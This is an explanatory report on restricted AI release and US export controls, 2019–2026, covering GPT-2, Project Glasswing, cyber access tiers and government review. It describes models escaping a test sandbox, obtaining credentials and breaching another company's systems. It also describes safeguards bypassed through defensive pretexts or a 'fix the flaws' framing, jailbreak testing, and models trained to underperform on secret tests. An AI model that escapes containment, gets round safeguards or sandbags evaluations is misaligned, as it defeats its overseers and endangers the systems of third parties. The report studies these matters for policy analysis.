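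According to the bureau, American companies made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, in 2020 in the existing categories that the rule changed. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where the new exception might not apply. The bureau expected the rule to have little effect on business. However, the categories included many ordinary products, so the figures do not measure how much spyware the rule might stop.

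Sellers could export from countries that would approve their sales. Israel, home of the spyware company NSO Group, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and licenses exports under its own laws. Even among members, each government decides which sales to approve, so a company refused by one country might get permission in another. The controls also rely on governments to restrict a trade in which governments are the main customers.

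## Staged and restricted release by AI developers, 2019–2026

AI developers began voluntarily limiting access to their models in 2019. At first they released models in stages, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2. By 2026 they were withholding the weights of their strongest models and vetting people who wanted to use those models for security work.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it had learned to do from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to produce fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company withheld the full model and its training code and data.

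OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Larger versions wrote more convincingly, and the staged release let the company study the risks of each before publishing the next.

Four outside research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model, and OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more willing to publish the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.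 OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000 in rented computing. A student in Munich also replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

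OpenAI therefore had a lead of about six months. It withheld the full model for roughly three months after an equivalent was public, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse, but nobody who had written code to carry it out. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the staff thought news coverage of GPT-2 had prompted it. They acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers called the delay a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

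The experiment influenced other developers, several of whom held back their own larger models. But Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI could rarely find out how far other groups had got in replicating its model. The company therefore had to choose release dates without knowing how much of its lead was left.

### Structured access

Staged release normally ends with the developer publishing the weights, but a leak can end it early. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

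Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers had concentrated too much on which information to publish. A developer can let people use a model without giving them the model file, which they could copy. Withholding only part of the information rarely works, because users then know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online could run the whole chatbot.

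Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

Under structured access, the model usually stays on the developer's servers. The developer decides who can use it and for what purpose, and prevents users from retraining it to remove its safeguards. The developer can also monitor requests, change the rules or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI did much of this with GPT-3 in 2020. It treated some uses as safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

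A developer that hosts a model can let customers use it without giving them a copy, although they can still pass on its answers. Cryptographers never had this option with their papers. Once a reviewer had given Merkle's paper to Gilmore in 1989, Xerox could not take it back.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

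The company limited access to Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to repair as much software as possible first. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

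For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, the kind of short summary that Merkle's Snefru produced. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that it had them in April.

Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview was a substantial advance. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was much better than earlier ones at developing exploits. According to The Decoder, the security firm XBOW found that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

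In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was available to Glasswing's members and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later Anthropic suspended both because of a US export order, and it restored them after the government lifted the controls.

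Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Fable notified the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had set the classifiers to be strict and expected them to block some harmless requests.

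The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of exploitation and other attack tasks. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one, but testers at AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It wanted them to be slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attacker before he used one widely.

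The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November. Restricting only Mythos models would no longer be enough, because Anthropic's general models have caught up with earlier Mythos versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Ordinary customers can use Opus 5.5, so its safeguards now have to block abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved organisations a few months earlier.

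### How a security team gets access

In October Anthropic began offering approved users three levels of access, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Glasswing's members moved to the highest.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | 2 days |
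| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants first prove their identity. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance, and they must provide evidence of their skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted past report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

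Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

After approval, most organisations have to switch on access for particular staff. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission to do security work for customers. At every level of access, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

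Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Businesses with strict privacy rules objected, and Anthropic relaxed the policy less than three months after launching it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Keeping data for 30 days is still the default, and only eligible customers can avoid it. Anthropic plans to let some organisations keep the monitoring records on cloud servers they control.

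If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its rules, it can reduce or end a customer's access at any time. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for one of the two higher levels on Anthropic's developer platform, even by accident, all its teams there lose access until it is back under the limit. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

The 2021 American export rule on hacking tools also depends on the buyer and the intended use. But an exporter has little control over how a program is used after delivering it, whereas Anthropic can monitor how a customer uses the model and cut off access.

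Since August, some customers have had indirect access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, would run on Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme has emphasised checking users more than limiting the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests, and planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Glasswing had about 50 participants at the time.

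When OpenAI approves a defender, its classifiers block fewer of that person's requests for authorised security work. OpenAI says it still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, or testing systems without permission. The company also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

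In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved defenders. Days earlier it had delayed its next model, Astra, which had shown "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests. The current model for security teams is GPT-6 Cyber.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By the start of June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them.

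Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cited a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws.

That percentage may understate the benefit. Glasswing's partners also scan their own private code, and they have no obvious need to record those repairs in a public ledger. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet show as fixed. But the ledger is better evidence of the benefit than the number of flaws found, because an unfixed flaw is still there when an attacker gets a similar model.

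Many open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, depend on volunteers who have little time to check reports of flaws. In April Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits for its models, partly for repairing flaws in widely used open-source programs. The partners also use Mythos to write repairs, but maintainers still have to check them and users have to install them.

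### Ways around the restrictions

Someone with permission to use a model can lie about what they are using it for. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The group got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the group broke into a small number of its targets.

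This happened before Mythos existed, and the group used a commercial product. It shows why Anthropic now asks applicants for evidence of their identity and of who authorised their tests. It also shows the value of keeping the weights private, because Anthropic could see the group's activity.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude in authoritarian countries. It also uses its classifiers to look for distillation, because the resulting model might have no safeguards.

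Other developers can make restrictions less useful by building their own models. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that Astra had critical hacking abilities. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, close to Mythos 5.1's score, but the two models faced different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

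### Kimi K3 and the open-weight models

OpenAI can restrict its models as Anthropic does, but developers of open-weight models cannot. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it called "Open Frontier Intelligence", and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July.

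Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. The first part of the test used the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The second part used AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones".

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
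| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this test that open-weight models still trail closed ones, though the gap is narrowing. It was widest on the most serious exploits. Their introduction describes open-weight models as comparable in performance to closed ones, but the results do not support claims of full parity.

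The network result is less precise because each model had only a few attempts. A model with a 25% success rate would have about a one-in-four chance of completing the attack at most once in ten attempts. However, one success was enough to show that an open-weight model could break into a weakly defended company network without human help, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

AISI and CAISI measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, but an attacker without approval would have to use them with the safeguards on. Anthropic's classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its exploitation tests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3, the weaker open model, may therefore be more useful to such an attacker.

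Estimates from AISI and Epoch AI suggest that open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If that gap holds, they should match the original Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. By then the best closed models will have surpassed it, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network already shows.

But defenders need to fix their software before attackers can find its flaws, and attackers do not need the best model to find them. An equally capable model could probably rediscover many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April. The restriction therefore seems to have given defenders six months to a year, during which maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger.

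### The critics' case

Critics of restricted release object that it gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. A developer that sells access may make decisions that suit its business, and outsiders may have no way to hold it to account.

Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. People who already have money, data or legal authority may also benefit most, as when employers use workplace surveillance software that employees can't use on them.

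Governments have so far done more to approve users than to give outsiders a say. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access, which worries other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, but that the countries where developers are based can withdraw it within days. The June export order had cut off users in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup.

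*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large general-purpose models, proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model. It also argued that a board would protect outside testers, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the best home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term, but the company still runs the project.

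The other main complaint is that restrictions leave out most defenders. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 participants. Large companies were much more likely to take part than small firms or volunteers whose programs those companies used. Safeguards often blocked the work of defenders who relied on general models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

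The companies have responded by widening access. Individuals can now apply for Anthropic's lowest level of access, which includes Mythos. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5, a general model, less strict safeguards than Fable 5's and expected them to intervene about 85% less often. Opus 5 can look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks penetration testing and exploit development for ordinary users, according to SecurityWeek.

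Wider access helps defenders, but it also gives the companies more people to check and more accounts that an attacker could steal. Solaiman and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2019, when each additional research partner made it more likely that GPT-2 would leak.

### Keeping models inside the company

In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

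Keeping a model internal would deny it to outside defenders as well as outside attackers. Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not make a model safe. In July, several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped from a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blamed the incident on OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards and its failure to isolate the test properly.

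## US government controls on AI models, 2025–2026

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first tried to control exports of AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule mainly restricted sales of chips for training AI, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad.

The rule exempted open-weight models and applied to closed weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that does a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need almost four months.

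A limit on computing is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts. But computing is only an indirect measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in hacking ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule had covered weights but left open whether a model was itself controlled technology. That question mattered a year later, when officials restricted two models whose weights nobody was exporting.

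### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Without the rule, the government depended on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let NIST receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for making results public. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials began work on a new policy.

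On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

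The tests measure what a model can do, which the Diffusion Rule did not attempt. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape review, so there is a practical reason to keep them secret. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. This review comes before even a restricted release like Project Glasswing, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days for the model.

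One section of Trump's order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

Other parts of the order were meant to help defenders. Officials had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm the results and decide which repairs were most urgent. They also had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Since Glasswing's partners had found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, coordinating repairs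 was probably more useful than paying for more searches. However, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which led the clearinghouse work, had not specifically requested money for it.

The Congressional Research Service also identified weaknesses in the voluntary review. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government computers holding sensitive details about the most powerful models would attract hackers.

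### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on one named company without first publishing a rule or inviting comments.

Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carried its report. Anthropic now needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. (EFF attributed the restriction to the executive order, but it came from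 this letter, which relied on export law.)

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. That evening it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans, much as the export rules of the 1990s left many Americans using browsers with weak encryption.

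Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later negotiated with Lutnick, while Dario Amodei, its chief executive, mostly stayed out of the talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that this helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable.

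The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, because officials knew who would be using it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing its misuse depended on the very safeguards that worried the government.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

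Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the agreement. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, Anthropic will let officials test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also tell the government about serious jailbreaks, lend staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for government research. These commitments cover future models, unlike the June letters, which concerned two models.

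### The government's reasons and Anthropic's account

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited a legal provision that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

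The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's earlier model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done, because other models that could do it were still on sale.

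Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to present the problem as minor. It had recently filed to go public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. By Anthropic's own summary, CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Officials also had a reasonable case for acting before all the facts were clear. Only the safeguards kept Fable's ordinary users from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and one bypass might have led to others. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who had just learned of a bypass could not immediately know how far it went. These reasons would justify a short pause better than a restriction lasting until further notice, especially since Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June.

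Critics suspected that the export order had another motive, the administration's feud with Anthropic. In March, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, conceded that the order might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it argued that the feud and the administration's secrecy gave people little reason to trust the decision.

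Part of the dispute arose because the AI industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion.

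Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the episode caused some disruption for Fable's users after the controls ended.

### Whether remote use is an export

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as something it could control, according to Mayer Brown. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a technical drawing for a missile part. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that people needed Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

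Even if a model counts as technology, letting a foreigner use it may not be an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives text, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

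The deemed export rule raises a similar difficulty. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the rule covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign national. Showing a foreign engineer a model's weights might qualify, but it is less clear that letting them chat with the model does.

The government could reply that some answers are dangerous technology. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need Fable's weights if it can get a working exploit from the model, and the 2021 rules on hacking tools already control some technical knowledge of this kind. Mayer Brown suggests a similarly narrow reading of the letter, that the bureau wanted to control the models' ability to produce attacks, not AI models in general. But the licence requirement applied to every use, including writing a letter or translating a recipe.

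The letter also restricted customers in every country, including Canada and Britain, even though the provision on military intelligence names particular countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could also cite the exemption in export rules for software that is already widely available to the public. The exemption fits Fable imperfectly, because customers could use the model but never got a copy, and it would not help with Mythos, which only approved organisations could use. Still, it creates a problem for the government's argument, because there was no export to control unless letting people use Fable counts as releasing it, and in that case Anthropic had already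 released it to the general public.

No court has settled whether these controls are lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. As in Bernstein's case, the government changed course before judges could decide whether it had gone too far.

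The Commerce Department has a more open option. Mayer Brown suggested that it could publish a temporary control describing the technical features that make a model dangerous. Developers would then know the limit in advance, and customers could tell which models the government might withdraw.

### Free speech and a running model

Opponents of the export order also invoked the constitutional right to free speech. EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the old restrictions on encryption software, and cited the principle that "code is speech".

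The 1990s cases support that argument less than EFF implied. They concerned source code that the plaintiffs wanted to publish, and neither Bernstein nor Junger won a lasting ruling against the export controls.

Weights also differ from source code, which a programmer can read to learn how a method works. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model that way. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

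But most of Fable's users wanted its help to write, study or program, not its weights. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably protects text from a language model as the product of a tool, even if the model has no rights of its own. They also classed limits on remote access as prior restraint, like the licensing rules that Bernstein had challenged. A court could therefore find that the government may restrict exports of the weights but needs a much better reason to stop people from using the model.

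National security might be such a reason. The judges in Junger's case required proof that the harm was real and that the rules would directly reduce it. A court applying their test to Fable would therefore have to consider Anthropic's finding that cheaper models could do the same work. The government might have had a stronger case for restricting Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

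### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The export order quickly affected OpenAI too. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it previewed the model that day to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

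CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. But the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The government's request delayed the public release by 13 days.

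Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) reported that Microsoft and several smaller companies also came. The White House did not publish the framework.

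Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, described some of the framework's contents. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and records who does. Several parts of the administration take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

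Reviewing a nearly finished model lets officials test something close to what customers will use. But if they find a serious problem, the company will already have spent most of the money and planned the launch, so any delay will be expensive.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This avoids a rule that officials could hardly enforce, but it limits the review to models whose developers can monitor users and cut off their access.

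More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy helps the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, while smaller competitors have to guess. Most small and open-source developers were absent from the early discussions. They may not need to submit anything now, but a small company building a stronger model cannot tell from public documents when it would have to.

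The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before its release.

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge what the reviews have achieved. The clearest changes came in June and July, before the framework existed, when Anthropic added a classifier and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. Outsiders cannot see whether later reviews found dangerous abilities, led to better safeguards, or took up time without doing either.

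The administration added another voluntary agreement at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The audits could give the public another source of evidence about the models if the companies publish the results.

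### How the review compares with the NSA's review of papers

The government had tried voluntary review before, when the NSA began reading cryptographers' papers in the early 1980s. The table compares the plan for that review with what is known about the new one.

| | Cryptography papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The NSA | Several agencies; the NSA's director decides which models qualify |
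| Timing | While a journal considered the paper | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model |
| Reasons | The NSA would explain its objections as far as it could | Officials share test results "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | To a panel of five | None in the executive order |
| Freedom to refuse | The author could publish anyway | The developer can decline, but may face an export order |

Cryptographers had a better chance of learning why the government objected to their work than AI developers do. Under the executive order, officials decide how much of their assessment to share, and the tests are secret, so a developer whose model fails may learn that it is dangerous without learning enough to fix it. CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that officials do discuss technical details in practice, but the order doesn't guarantee it.

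Cryptographers could also appeal to a panel that the NSA did not control. Trump's executive order creates no such panel and states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. The unpublished framework may include a way to appeal. If it doesn't, a dissatisfied company can only negotiate or sue over a separate measure, such as an export order.

A model that finds flaws is useful for both of the NSA's conflicting missions, so involving several agencies could make the review fairer. On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models for their own staff. The agencies that judge whether a model is too dangerous to release may therefore be among its first users.

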